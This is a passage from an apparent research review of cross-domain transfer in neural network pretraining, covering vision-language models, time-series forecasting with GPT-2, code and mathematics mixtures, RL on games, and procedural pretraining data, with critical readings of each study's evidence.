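In a third test, they removed some of the instructions with pictures. Removing those about perception hurt performance on general questions and text reading the most, while removing those about reasoning did little damage anywhere. They concluded that visual reasoning comes mainly from the text, and perception mainly from later training on pictures. But there were three times as many perception instructions as reasoning ones (1.8 million against 0.6 million), so we would expect removing them to do more harm.

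Text pretraining improved perception, but no particular kind of text was responsible. On a new test of whether a model can tell if an object appears in a picture, the model trained on varied web pages did best, and its lead was clearest for small and medium-sized objects. Han and colleagues suggest this is because web text mentions many minor things that more specialised text leaves out.

To look at reasoning more directly, Han and colleagues asked models to explain their answers and had another language model grade the explanations. Increasing code-based reasoning text from 0 to 100% raised the share of logically sound explanations from 4.5% to only 9.5%, while the average length of explanations grew from 8 words to 53. They acknowledge that the extra length may be a matter of style.

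Finally, they trained two models with seven billion weights on a trillion tokens each. One used the mixture that had been best for language, and the other a "balanced" mixture with more code and mathematics and much less literature. These are the scores after training on pictures:

| Text mixture | General | Knowledge | Text and charts | Vision-centric | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for language | 46.9 | 28.4 | 21.5 | 46.3 | 37.3 |
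| Balanced | 49.6 | 29.0 | 23.6 | 46.6 | 38.6 |

The balanced mixture scored higher in every group, so the recipe seems to work at a larger scale. But the gains don't fit very well with the explanation that reasoning text mainly builds visual reasoning. If it did, the knowledge and vision-centric scores should have risen most. They rose by 0.7 and 0.3 points, while the two perception groups rose by more than two points each. The balanced model also had better perplexity (7.5 against 8.7) and slightly better accuracy on text-only tests, so it may have improved on images simply because it was a better language model.

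### ORCA: matching new data to familiar data

Han and colleagues relied on captions to link pictures with words, but many kinds of data have no captions. Shen, Li and colleagues introduced ORCA, a general method for such data, in *Cross-Modal Fine-Tuning* (2023). ORCA first trains a new input layer to produce vectors with a similar distribution to those of data the pretrained model already handles, such as labelled text. Then it fine-tunes the whole network on the new task. The idea is that the pretrained weights will be more useful if the new inputs resemble those the model already handles.

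García-de-Herreros and colleagues tested ORCA's two steps separately in *What Explains the Success of Cross-Modal Fine-Tuning with ORCA?* (2024). Training the input layer first did not help on two-dimensional data. On one-dimensional sequences, some of this training was necessary, but more of it did not improve results. Fine-tuning the model made the biggest difference on four of the six datasets. Making new data resemble text is therefore a less important part of ORCA than its design would lead one to expect. For two-dimensional tasks, ORCA starts from a model trained on images, so only its results on sequences are evidence about transfer from text.

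### Forecasting with a mostly frozen GPT-2

A time series is already a sequence of numbers, so it should suit a transformer better than a picture does. In *One Fits All* (2023), Zhou, Niu and colleagues used nearly the same method as Lu and colleagues' frozen pretrained transformer. They rescaled each series, cut it into patches of consecutive values, fed these to GPT-2 as tokens, and used a final linear layer to produce the forecast. They reported that this matched or beat specialised forecasting methods.

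In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) asked what GPT-2 was contributing. They reran One Fits All and two similar systems: Time-LLM, which uses a frozen LLaMA, and CALF, which adapts GPT-2 with LoRA. They also built three simpler versions of each system. The first removed the language model and passed the patches straight to the final layer. The second replaced the language model with a single attention layer, and the third replaced it with a single small transformer block. These replacements started from random weights and were trained with the rest of the system.

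For One Fits All, the mean squared errors on four of the datasets were as follows (lower is better):

| Data | GPT-2 | No language model | One attention layer | One transformer block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer temperature (ETTh1) | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.465 | 0.525 |
| Weather | 0.226 | 0.245 | 0.226 | 0.228 |
| Road traffic | 0.420 | 0.439 | 0.415 | 0.409 |
| Electricity use | 0.169 | 0.165 | 0.162 | 0.157 |

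"Transformer" in the first row refers to an electrical transformer. Across 13 datasets and two error measures, one of the simpler versions beat Time-LLM in all 26 comparisons, CALF in 22 and One Fits All in 19.

These counts compare each language model with three simpler versions at once, so if all four versions were equally good, one of the simpler ones would come first in about 19 or 20 of 26 comparisons by chance. The result for One Fits All therefore suggests that GPT-2 made no difference, while the result for Time-LLM suggests that LLaMA made the forecasts slightly worse. Training Time-LLM on the weather data also took 3,003 minutes, compared with about two minutes for the simpler versions.

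Tan and colleagues also tested CALF with its language model, GPT-2, kept in place but given different starting weights. In 16 comparisons among four variants, a randomly initialized GPT-2 with all its weights trained did best eight times, while the original setup, a pretrained GPT-2 tuned with LoRA, did best three times. When GPT-2 was frozen, text-trained weights beat random ones in 14 of the 16 comparisons, as they had on lists and images in 2021. But they reduced error by at most about 3%, and this advantage disappeared once the random network was trained.

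If GPT-2 had given One Fits All a special ability to track order, shuffling the input values should have raised its error more than that of the simpler versions. On ETTh1, shuffling raised the error by 62% for One Fits All, 59% for the version without a language model and 69% for the one with an attention layer.

Language pretraining showed no advantage when data was scarce, either. With a tenth of the training data, Time-LLM did about as well without LLaMA as with it, and CALF usually did worse than its simpler versions. In control, by contrast, LaMo's lead over the Decision Transformer was largest when there were few recordings.

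### The reply: eight billion observations

Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, argue that these tests were too small and too similar to the training data to show what language models can do. They trained one GPT-2 forecaster on 55 datasets together, then tested it on ten of those and seven it had not seen. The whole collection has more than eight billion observations.

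They compared a text-trained GPT-2, a random GPT-2 and no GPT-2, using two ways of connecting the model. In the first, an attention layer turns the series into combinations of word embeddings, and GPT-2 stays frozen. The text-trained version beat the random one on all 17 datasets, but this is weak evidence that text pretraining helps, because the frozen random GPT-2 did so badly that removing it always improved the forecasts. Removing the language model also gave the best forecasts on four of the ten familiar datasets. All four were electricity or traffic datasets that Tan and colleagues had also used, so the two groups don't really disagree on these.

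The other design trains all of GPT-2's weights, which makes the comparison with random weights much fairer. Here text pretraining helped on seven of the ten familiar datasets and five of the seven new ones. On the new datasets, its effect on squared error ranged from a 27% reduction for wind data to a 9% increase for traffic data, with a median reduction of about 4%.

Qiu and colleagues found the largest benefits on series whose statistical behaviour changes over time, such as exchange rates. It is reasonable to expect transfer to help under this condition. Tan and colleagues' benchmarks mostly didn't test forecasting on unfamiliar datasets. A stronger language model, Qwen3, did not consistently improve the forecasts.

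However, Qiu and colleagues also gave GPT-2 a written prompt with the dataset's name, background and summary statistics. The forecasts were noticeably worse without it, especially on new datasets. A text-trained model can use a phrase like "daily stock prices" much better than a randomly initialized one can. Part of the gain may therefore be transfer with shared content, and that part doesn't show that text-trained weights are good at processing bare numbers.

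### A head start or a better forecast?

Two other studies disagree about whether a network that starts from random weights eventually catches up with one pretrained on text. *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up* (2025) reports that text-trained weights kept a lower validation loss than random ones throughout training. But an instruction-tuned version did worse than random weights for the first six million tokens of time-series data, even though it was better at language tasks.

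*LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) describes a large early advantage from text pretraining that later disappears. After 128 training steps, a text-trained model with LoRA in its attention layers had an error of 20.1, compared with 154.5 for its randomly initialized counterpart. By step 4,096 the two had reached similar errors, though the randomly initialized models needed roughly three times as much training to get there. Rothermel and colleagues had seen the same pattern with CIFAR-10 images split into patches.

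Even models pretrained on time series can be hard to distinguish from randomly initialized ones. *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compares seven pretrained models with random networks of the same design, using their frozen features to classify series. Only NuTime had a clear advantage after correction for multiple tests. The average gain from pretraining was modest, and older methods with no large-scale pretraining remained competitive. English text is unlikely to prepare a network for such data much better than other time series do.

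### Which gains survive a matched baseline

Image classification offers the strongest evidence that text pretraining can help with tasks that share no content with text. Fully trained networks still gain from text pretraining on several image datasets, including ImageNet, although Luo and Shen used the same learning rate with and without it. Their random-label test also suggests that much of the gain comes from easier training, which other kinds of pretraining might provide. Pang and colleagues' frozen-block experiment still needs a matched random control.

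Text pretraining helps with visual question answering, and the kind of text matters somewhat. Because the task itself requires English, this doesn't show that a model learns to see from words alone.

The gain from text pretraining disappears on the standard forecasting benchmarks. On unfamiliar series, Qiu and colleagues' fully trained comparison still shows a small average advantage for text pretraining. The obvious next experiment is to repeat that comparison without the written prompts for both the text-trained and the randomly initialized GPT-2.

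## Does training on text, code or mathematics carry over to other kinds of reasoning?

Models trained on text can continue patterns made of arbitrary symbols, and training on code or mathematics sometimes improves other kinds of reasoning. More code in pretraining improves performance on some formal tasks but reduces knowledge of the world, and studies disagree about its effect on reasoning. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or simple games can raise scores in other domains, but these gains may come mostly from skills the model already had.

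Most of these tasks use ordinary tokens, unlike control tasks that use joint angles, so the model keeps its vocabulary. Its web training data may also contain similar problems, or even the same ones.

### Completing patterns in the prompt

Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, tested what language models can do with abstract sequences without any further training. A prompt of the kind they used is:

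2 7 1, 7 2; 6 4 9, 4 6; 3 8 5,

The right continuation is "8 3", because the rule is to swap the first two digits and drop the third. The model has to work out the rule from the two examples.

A harder test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Mirchandani and colleagues wrote the grids out row by row as digits and gave them to language models as text. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 solved 85 of 800 puzzles, GPT-4 solved 77 and Google's PaLM solved 42. A hand-designed search program had solved 130. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) reports that among LLaMA models, which differ mainly in size, the larger ones did better.

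Small formatting details mattered a lot. If the digits are written without spaces, the model may process "86" as one token, which hides a rule about swapping single digits. Mirchandani and colleagues think this is why language models had seemed very bad at ARC in earlier tests.

ARC is public, so the puzzles and their solutions may have been in the pretraining data. To check whether the model relied on memorised solutions, the researchers replaced the digits with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. If 8 becomes "falls" and 6 becomes "+#", for example, the model has to turn "falls +# falls +#" into "+# falls +# falls", and a memorised string of digits doesn't help. The model solved an average of 44 puzzles across five random alphabets, down from 85 with digits.

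That fall could mean that the model had memorised the other 41 solutions, or that odd tokens make a puzzle harder to read. A second test helps separate these explanations. Mirchandani and colleagues generated new patterns by combining simple operations such as reversing, shifting and repeating, so there were no solutions to memorise. Accuracy was 75% with ordinary symbols and 58% with random ones. Random tokens reduced the model's successes by about a quarter on new patterns and about half on ARC. Memorisation may explain some of the difference, or random tokens may do more damage on harder problems. Testing the random alphabets on new puzzles as hard as ARC's would settle the question.

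Forty-four puzzles is far too many to solve by guessing. The skill must come from pretraining, but it's unclear how much of it comes from ordinary prose, because web text is also full of tables, number sequences and code.

### From translation to integrals

Noorbakhsh, Sulaiman and colleagues (2021) ran an earlier experiment on a more narrowly trained model. In *Pretrained Language Models are Symbolic Mathematics Solvers too!*, they fine-tuned mBART, which had been trained to translate English into Romanian, to find integrals. They wrote each formula with the operator first, so the input 3x² becomes "× 3 ^ x 2" and the correct output, x³, is "^ x 3". They compared the fine-tuned model with a network of the same dimensions trained from scratch on the same million examples.

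The translation model scored higher on two of three sets of integrals (87.4% against 79.4%, and 92.2% against 83.4%) and slightly lower on the third (86.2% against 87.4%). It did worse on first-order differential equations (62.2% against 71.8%) and much worse on second-order ones (17.9% against 39.9%). Noorbakhsh and colleagues suggest that differential equations need a kind of recursion that translation doesn't teach.

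A more mundane explanation is that the translation model trained for only 15 passes through the data, while the other network trained for about 100. With 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the translation model was ahead on the differential equations too. This matches the results for control and images, where text pretraining helps most when data or training time is short. Contamination is unlikely to matter much because a program generated the formulas at random.

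### Changing the share of code

On ARC, text-davinci-001 solved 11 puzzles and its successor, text-davinci-002, solved 64. Fu and Khot had speculated in 2022 that pretraining on code was partly responsible for the newer models' better reasoning. Comparing existing models can't test this because they differ in too many other ways, so researchers started training their own models with different amounts of code.

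In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) trained models with 374 million weights on mixtures of English web pages and GitHub code, using five random seeds per mixture. In one set of runs, the total stayed at 132 billion tokens, so more code meant less English. In another, every model received 132 billion tokens of English plus the code. Because the extra code also meant longer training, they trained control models on the same total number of tokens, all in English.

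Code helped when the output was formal. One task was turning a sentence such as "A hedgehog ate the cake" into a logical form like eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = cake). The hardest test items used familiar grammar in new positions, such as "on the mat" attached to the subject when the training sentences attached such phrases only to objects. Going from no code to all code would raise accuracy on these items by 14.7 points with the total amount of training data held fixed, or by 16.5 points with code added on top. Both figures are extrapolated from a fitted line, since the highest shares of code tested were 90% and 50% respectively. The gain seems to come from assigning roles to words correctly, because code did not generally make the models better at balancing brackets.

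Scores on multiple-choice arithmetic also improved with more code, but when the total amount of training data was fixed, they peaked at 40 to 50% code and then declined. More code came with lower scores on general knowledge, on finding the shared part of a group of words, and on turning active sentences into passive ones. These scores fell even when the amount of English stayed the same, so a shortage of English can't be the whole explanation.

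Petty and colleagues then looked at the non-code tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of 204 varied tasks. With the total amount of training data fixed, more code made results on multiple-choice tasks vary significantly more and raised the upper quartile of its effects, but the average effect was not significant. They conclude that code is helpful on balance, but it seems safer to say that it helps a lot on some tasks.

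In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) ran a larger set of experiments at the company Cohere, training 64 models with 470 million or 2.8 billion weights. They first trained the smaller models on 200 billion tokens each, varying the share of code from 0 to 100%. Natural-language reasoning scores were highest at 25% code, 3.4% above those with no code. World knowledge scores fell by 3.4% at 25% code and by 31% at 75% code. These changes are relative, so a 3.4% gain on a score of 50 would be less than two points.

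The order of training on code and text mattered more than the proportion of code. A model trained first on code and then mostly on text beat a text-only model on reasoning by 8.8%. Starting with an equal mix of code and text before the text phase gave nearly the same gain (8.2%) and also improved world knowledge by 4.1%. Code quality mattered too, as replacing a tenth of the code with formally verified synthetic programs raised language reasoning by 9% among models trained only on code.

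The 11 benchmarks labelled as reasoning include question answering, sentence completion and working out what a pronoun refers to. Many of them need little of what most people would call reasoning.

### The larger study that disagreed

Aryabumi and colleagues wrote, in a passage quoted by VentureBeat, that their findings should hold for larger models. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion using much more data. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, they built a corpus of ten trillion tokens and trained models with and without its code. The model trained with code scored 14.38% lower on mathematics, in relative terms.

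Part of the disagreement is about what counts as code. Aryabumi and colleagues included markup such as HTML and Markdown, and in some runs also notebooks and question-and-answer pages. Zhao and colleagues counted only standalone programs with the comments removed. They kept documents that mix code with explanations in the training data for both models, and suggest that such documents produced the gains in earlier work. That is plausible, but they did not test it by removing those documents.

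A more serious problem with the design is that Zhao and colleagues replaced the code with more of everything else, including mathematics. The extra mathematics could explain why the model without code scored better, even if code does no harm to reasoning. They acknowledge this trade-off in an appendix. Replacing the code with ordinary web pages while holding the amount of mathematics fixed would give a much clearer answer.

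The results also vary between models. In the main comparison, code lowered the score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, by 47%, but in all four of the other models trained, the version with code scored higher on that benchmark. All four still had a lower average across mathematics tests with code, by between 1.3 and 5.0 points. Under a fixed budget, including code probably reduces mathematics performance modestly, but 14% is not a reliable estimate of the reduction.

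Zhao and colleagues got more from changing the mathematics itself. They trained a simple classifier to tell code from prose and used it to select mathematical documents laid out like code, with indented steps and explicit subgoals. Replacing ordinary mathematics with these documents raised the average mathematics score by 17.56%. The gains were largest on hard problems, while the score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell by 6.29%. Step-by-step structure seems to help even when the text isn't code.

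Training on code may weaken physical common sense. Zhao and colleagues found that models trained with code scored slightly lower on PIQA and HellaSwag, which ask about everyday physical situations. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) found the same pattern in models with a billion weights. The correlation between the share of code and the score was −0.94 on HellaSwag and −0.77 on PIQA, but 0.51 on a test of social reasoning. These correlations are based on only three shares of code, between 25 and 45%.

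Small experiments can also miss real effects. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) varied 30% of the pretraining data, and only 14 of 27 tasks showed a detectable effect from training on the task itself. If even direct training often has no detectable effect, failing to detect transfer from code to another task is weak evidence that none exists.

### Reinforcement learning and imitation on mathematics

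After pretraining, developers usually train a model further on problems whose answers a program can check. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions token by token. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it writes its own solutions and receives a reward when the final answer is right. If two of its eight attempts at a problem succeed, the average reward is 0.25. Training then makes the two successful attempts more likely, because they scored above that average, and the six failures less likely. Transfer here means improvement over the same model before this extra training, not over a randomly initialized model.

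Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two methods on the same mathematics problems, starting from Qwen3-14B-Base, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A larger Qwen model wrote the solutions for the supervised version. These are the scores, in percent:

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Coding | Planning | Medicine | Following instructions |
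|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 42.6 | 29.7 | 10.7 | 37.6 | 69.2 |
| Supervised | 49.8 | 55.9 | 21.9 | 68.6 | 34.8 | 42.3 |
| Reinforcement | 53.8 | 57.7 | 40.6 | 65.4 | 40.2 | 70.0 |

Supervised training and reinforcement learning both improved performance in mathematics, science and planning. But the supervised model got worse at coding, medicine and following instructions, while the model trained with reinforcement learning improved or held steady in every area tested.

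The planning scores are probably not good evidence of planning ability. The untrained model scored 10.7%, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer at all and that both methods fixed this. On the other three reasoning tests (science, coding and medicine), reinforcement learning added an average of 9.5 points and supervised training added 0.9. Excluding planning therefore lowers the total transfer, but reinforcement learning still transfers more than supervised training.

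Format may also explain some of the damage from supervised training. On a yes-or-no test of spotting made-up facts, the supervised model's score fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. Like the robot controller that scored almost zero on yes-or-no questions about pictures, the model had probably stopped answering in the expected form.

Huan and colleagues also audited more than 20 published models and found that those trained with reinforcement learning transferred better. They measured this with an index that divides the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics:

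$$\text{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{relative gain on other tasks}}{\text{relative gain in mathematics}}$$

The index can be misleading when a starting score is very low or when mathematics barely improves, so the raw scores are better evidence. A second supervised model, trained on solutions without long reasoning, had an index of 741.5 on other reasoning tasks, compared with 79.6 for the reinforcement-trained model, even though it had become worse at coding and medicine. Nearly all of its relative gain came from the planning test.

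Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's word choices less than imitation did, and mostly shifted words that organise an argument, such as "But" and "So". This may explain why imitation does more harm. However, the supervised model was trained to copy another model's style, while the reinforcement-trained model was trained on its own writing, so the source of the text could also explain the difference. A fair comparison would train the supervised model on the original model's own correct solutions.

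*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a comparison that avoids most of the format problem, because the starting model already answered GSM8K questions in the right form. That model got 83% of them right. Reinforcement learning on finding counterexamples raised the score to 88%, while the score after supervised training was 82%. Both tasks are mathematical, so the transfer is between closely related skills.

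Imitation can also transfer if the training material is suitable. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) turned the search records of strong board-game programs into written reasoning, with candidate moves, likely replies and estimates of who is winning (*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*). Supervised training on these records alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 24.1 to 36.6. A base model may gain a lot just from learning to write out its reasoning, so this result needs a control trained on equally long records with the game logic scrambled.

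### Which domains help which?

Mathematics seems to be one of the more useful domains to train on. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers four domains and calculates an accuracy that a model trained in one is guaranteed to reach in each of the others. The guarantee improved in nine of the 12 pairs of training and test domains. Training on mathematics raised it in every other domain, by up to 25.9 points on general reasoning, but training on database queries lowered it for mathematics by 4.0 points.

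Training in one domain can also hurt performance in another. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that practice on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which some speakers always lie, helped with mathematics but hurt coding, and that training on code hurt mathematics. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) proposes choosing training domains by checking whether the weight updates for one domain point in the same direction as those for the others.

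Transfer may depend more on what the model learns within a domain than on which domain it is. *Gym-V* (2026) reports that transfer between visual games is limited and sometimes negative, because a model can learn a default strategy that is wrong for the next game. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) makes a similar argument for language models, and reports that deliberately changing the reasoning strategy improved results on unfamiliar tasks.

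### Training on games, testing on mathematics

Games are attractive for training because a program can generate endless positions and score them automatically. In *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025), reinforcement learning on a set of logic puzzles raised mathematics scores by an average of 8.22%. The gains were on problems of medium difficulty, with little or no improvement on the easiest and hardest ones. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Guertler and colleagues, 2025) had models play competitive games against improving versions of themselves, and also reported improved mathematical performance.

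Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, compared games directly with mathematics and code. They drew each game as a grid of text characters and trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 of them. Two more copies of the model trained on 100 mathematics problems and 100 coding problems with the same settings. All then answered 3,100 questions from Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated puzzles:

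| Training | Reasoning Gym accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 56.04 |
| Code | 58.98 |
| Mathematics | 62.29 |
| Games | 63.48 |

The gain of 7.4 points over the untrained copy is substantial, but the lead of games over mathematics is much less certain. Its reported interval, 0.38 to 2.02 points, accounts for random variation in the choice of questions but not between training runs. The comparison may also have favoured games. With 32 problems per update and 100 updates, the mathematics model would have seen each of its 100 problems about 32 times, whereas a game can produce a new layout each time. A larger set of mathematics problems might well have put mathematics ahead.

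Contamination is a particular worry here because many of the experiments use Qwen models and public mathematics tests. If a model has already seen the test questions, training on games might only make it better at recalling the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that contamination has made some reinforcement-learning results unreliable. Researchers can avoid the problem by testing on problems written after the model's pretraining ended, or on newly generated ones.

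GlyphBench included both kinds of test. A program generates Reasoning Gym's puzzles, so memorised answers can't explain the gain there, but some of its categories, such as games and grid puzzles, resemble the training games. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also used MathArena, which collects recent competition problems to avoid contamination, and the change there was inconclusive. So there is good evidence for transfer from games to puzzles, but still none for transfer to fresh competition mathematics. The models are also small, with four billion weights in Qwen3.5-4B and 14 billion in Huan and colleagues' model.

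### New skills or old ones drawn out?

The other objection is that reinforcement learning makes a model use what it learned in pretraining more reliably, rather than teaching it new reasoning. Researchers call this elicitation. The *SPIRAL* project's own overview describes self-play this way, as selecting reasoning patterns that the pretrained model already has.

The pattern of transfer fits this account. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that models improved at mathematics, coding and science, which are common in pretraining data, after training on other domains. They improved at logic, simulation and reading tables, which are rarer, mostly after training on them directly. Even within mathematics and coding, training on other domains raised scores much less on the hardest tests. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey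 of training environments, draws the same conclusion. But the rare domains may also have less in common with the others, in which case training on other domains would help little even if it did teach new skills.

A common check is to give the original model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, its chance of at least one success in $k$ independent tries is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

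A model that solves a problem only 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries. If reinforcement learning later raises its single-try success rate to 60%, the training has made an existing ability more reliable rather than created a new one. Repeated sampling is a poor test for existing ability on multiple-choice questions, because enough guesses will always hit the answer. Solving a problem that the original model never solves is better evidence of a new ability, though the original model could still have the skill and show it very rarely.

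A more decisive experiment would start with a model whose pretraining data is fully known and contains no examples of the target skill, train it on a different domain, and then test the skill with new problems. Alibaba has not published Qwen's pretraining data, so the experiments on Qwen models can't rule out that the models saw examples of the skill during pretraining.

Transfer could still pose a safety risk even if training only elicits abilities the model already has. If practice on games can bring out mathematical ability hidden in the pretrained weights, it might also bring out abilities that the developers never tested for.

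## Can meaningless data teach a language model to reason?

Training small language models briefly on meaningless sequences before text helps them learn text faster. It can also improve some skills, such as looking up an earlier item or following a chain of facts. The gains on general reasoning tests are mostly small, and the largest model in these studies has only three billion weights.

In these experiments, researchers train a model on non-language data first and text later, the reverse of the usual order. Because a simple program generates the non-language data, they can change one property at a time and see whether the benefit remains, which is hard to do with Wikipedia.

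### From piano music to brackets

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020), in *Learning Music Helps You Read*, trained LSTMs on various kinds of data, froze them, and trained only the word embeddings on Spanish. An LSTM trained on random words reached a perplexity of 493 on Spanish text. Pretraining on piano music instead lowered this to 256, nested brackets to 171, and Java code without comments to 139. Pairs of matching symbols that crossed freely worked as well as nested ones.

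A follow-up, *Injecting structural hints* (Papadimitriou and Jurafsky, 2023), used transformers of GPT-2's size and trained the whole network on English, Japanese or Basque after pretraining. In all three languages, pretraining on crossing brackets worked best, followed by nested brackets, repeated blocks of tokens, and random tokens. *Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026) returns to music and attributes the benefit of music pretraining to long-range links and hierarchy, which music shares with language.

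Both earlier studies used a model trained on random tokens as the baseline, rather than one with random weights. Later work found that training on random tokens can make a model worse at learning text, so these comparisons may overstate how much the structured data helped.

Recorded robot behaviour has shown much weaker transfer to language. In *Can Offline Reinforcement Learning Help Natural Language Understanding?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained small Decision Transformers on 11 control datasets and then fine-tuned them on six language tasks. The models' average scores ranged from 63.7 to 65.5, compared with 64.1 for random weights and 67.4 after training on Wikipedia. The best model's gain over random weights came almost entirely from two tasks with two possible answers, where it was right only 54% and 51% of the time. Shuffling the recordings made little difference, so these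 results are poor evidence that learning to control a body prepares a model for language.

### The main kinds of procedural data

Procedural pretraining is a short stage of training on procedural data before ordinary pretraining. Researchers then usually replace the embedding and output layers, since the new text has a different vocabulary, and train the whole model as normal. These are the most common kinds of data:

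| Data | Example | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets | ( [ { } ] ) | The bracket that closes the latest open one |
| Crossing brackets | ( [ { ] ) } | Closing brackets, in any order |
| Set | 1 2 2 → 1 2 | The list without duplicates |
| Sort | 3 1 2 → 1 2 3 | The list in ascending order |
| Union | 1 2 and 2 3 → 1 2 3 | Both lists combined, without duplicates |
| Stack | push 1, push 2, push 3, pop → 2 1 | The items left, starting from the top |
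| Cellular automaton | 0 0 0 1 0 → 0 0 1 1 0 | The next row of cells |

A stack works like a pile of plates, where "push" puts an item on top and "pop" takes the top one off. The automaton in the table is Rule 110, in which a 0 becomes a 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes a 0 only if both of its neighbours are 1.

### Each kind of data helps with different skills

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, first tested tiny transformers on simple tasks, with no language involved. In the recall task, the model sees 30 keys, each followed by a value, and then one of the keys again. It has to output the value that went with that key. These are some of the average accuracies over ten seeds, in percent:

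| Procedural data | Recall | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
| Nested brackets, 4 types | 98.3 | 52.7 | 35.7 | 56.3 |
| Nested brackets, 16 types | 96.9 | 87.8 | 83.5 | 95.5 |
| Crossing brackets, 4 types | 7.3 | 54.5 | 87.8 | 61.0 |
| Stack | 55.2 | 62.3 | 34.9 | 21.3 |
| Rule 110 | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.1 | 76.9 |

"Reversed addition" means writing the numbers backwards, so that the model reaches the units first and can carry digits as it goes.

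Training on nested brackets raised recall accuracy from 11% to 98%. This makes some sense, because closing a bracket correctly requires finding an earlier token and using it. But training on the same four types of bracket more than halved accuracy on reversed addition, and stack training ruined performance on sorting. Procedural data can therefore do a lot of harm if it doesn't suit the task.

The order of the tokens is essential. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each sequence of the best data for recall, accuracy fell back to 10%. But even independent random tokens helped in the control experiments, so the two benefits may have different causes.

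The jump in recall is less dramatic given how small these transformers are, with two layers and vectors of only 16 numbers. Training on brackets makes recall much easier for such a small network to learn, but Zhong and Andreas's wider two-layer models learned a similar lookup task perfectly without any procedural data.

### How much text can procedural data replace?

Jiang and colleagues then trained larger models, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, on web text, code or mathematics problems. Adding about two million tokens of set, sort or union data at the start of training improved the models in all three cases. Those tokens amounted to only 0.3% of the web text, 0.2% of the code and 0.1% of the mathematics.

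They also measured how much ordinary data the procedural data could replace. The models matched the baseline's loss with 55% of the text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics. After training on 82 million procedural tokens, a model with 1.3 billion weights needed 66% of the text or 75% of the code.

Perplexity falls slowly late in training, so fairly small improvements can produce such large savings. With the full amount of text, union data lowered the 1.3-billion-weight model's perplexity from 28.8 to 27.3, or about 5%. Scores on two tests of everyday reasoning rose by less than one point each, but Jiang and colleagues don't state the model's size for those tests.

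The comparison probably favours procedural data somewhat, because Jiang and colleagues tried many sequence lengths and amounts of procedural training but used published recipes for the baselines.

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) had reported a similar saving with crossing brackets in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*. A one-billion-parameter model reached the baseline's loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total instead of 1.63 billion, a saving of 33%. The 1.10 billion included only 30 million tokens of brackets. They divided the text saved by the brackets used and found that each bracket replaced about 17 tokens of text.

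They proposed that useful data should have a hierarchical structure, like sentences, in which phrases contain other phrases, and be simple enough for a transformer to learn a rule that works on longer sequences. Crossing brackets, which interleave one nested sequence for each type of bracket, meet both conditions. Nested brackets of several types meet only the first under their theory, and they helped less. Copying a string meets neither condition and did not help.

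Some of their controls suggest that the kind of early training matters. A model pretrained on random symbols was worse at learning text than one with no pretraining. The researchers also generated imitation data with the same frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples as the real brackets, but without the rule that every bracket must close. All of these imitations did worse than the real brackets, though matching triples worked better than matching pairs. Adding more bracket training also hurt after a point.

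### Automata with a new rule every time

Brackets always follow the same few rules. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) gave every sequence its own rule to add variety.

The automaton is a 12 × 12 grid in which each cell has one of ten states. A small neural network with random weights determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. Each sequence uses a new random network, and each 2 × 2 block of cells becomes one token, so a grid is 36 tokens. To predict the next grid, the language model has to infer the hidden rule from the earlier grids. Language models do something similar when they pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt.

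After training on 164 million tokens of this data, models with 400 million to three billion weights learned text, code or mathematics faster. In the main comparisons, their final perplexity was 4 to 6% lower than without the automata, and they reached the baseline's final perplexity with 1.3 to 1.6 times fewer tokens. Lee and colleagues searched for good learning rates for every method, including the baseline, which makes these gains more convincing than most in this literature.

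Training first on the automata even worked better than training first on ten times as many tokens of ordinary text. Lee and colleagues suggest that early training on text mostly teaches a model which words tend to occur together, whereas the automata require it to infer a rule from the start. Simpler automata worked best for code and more complex ones for web text.

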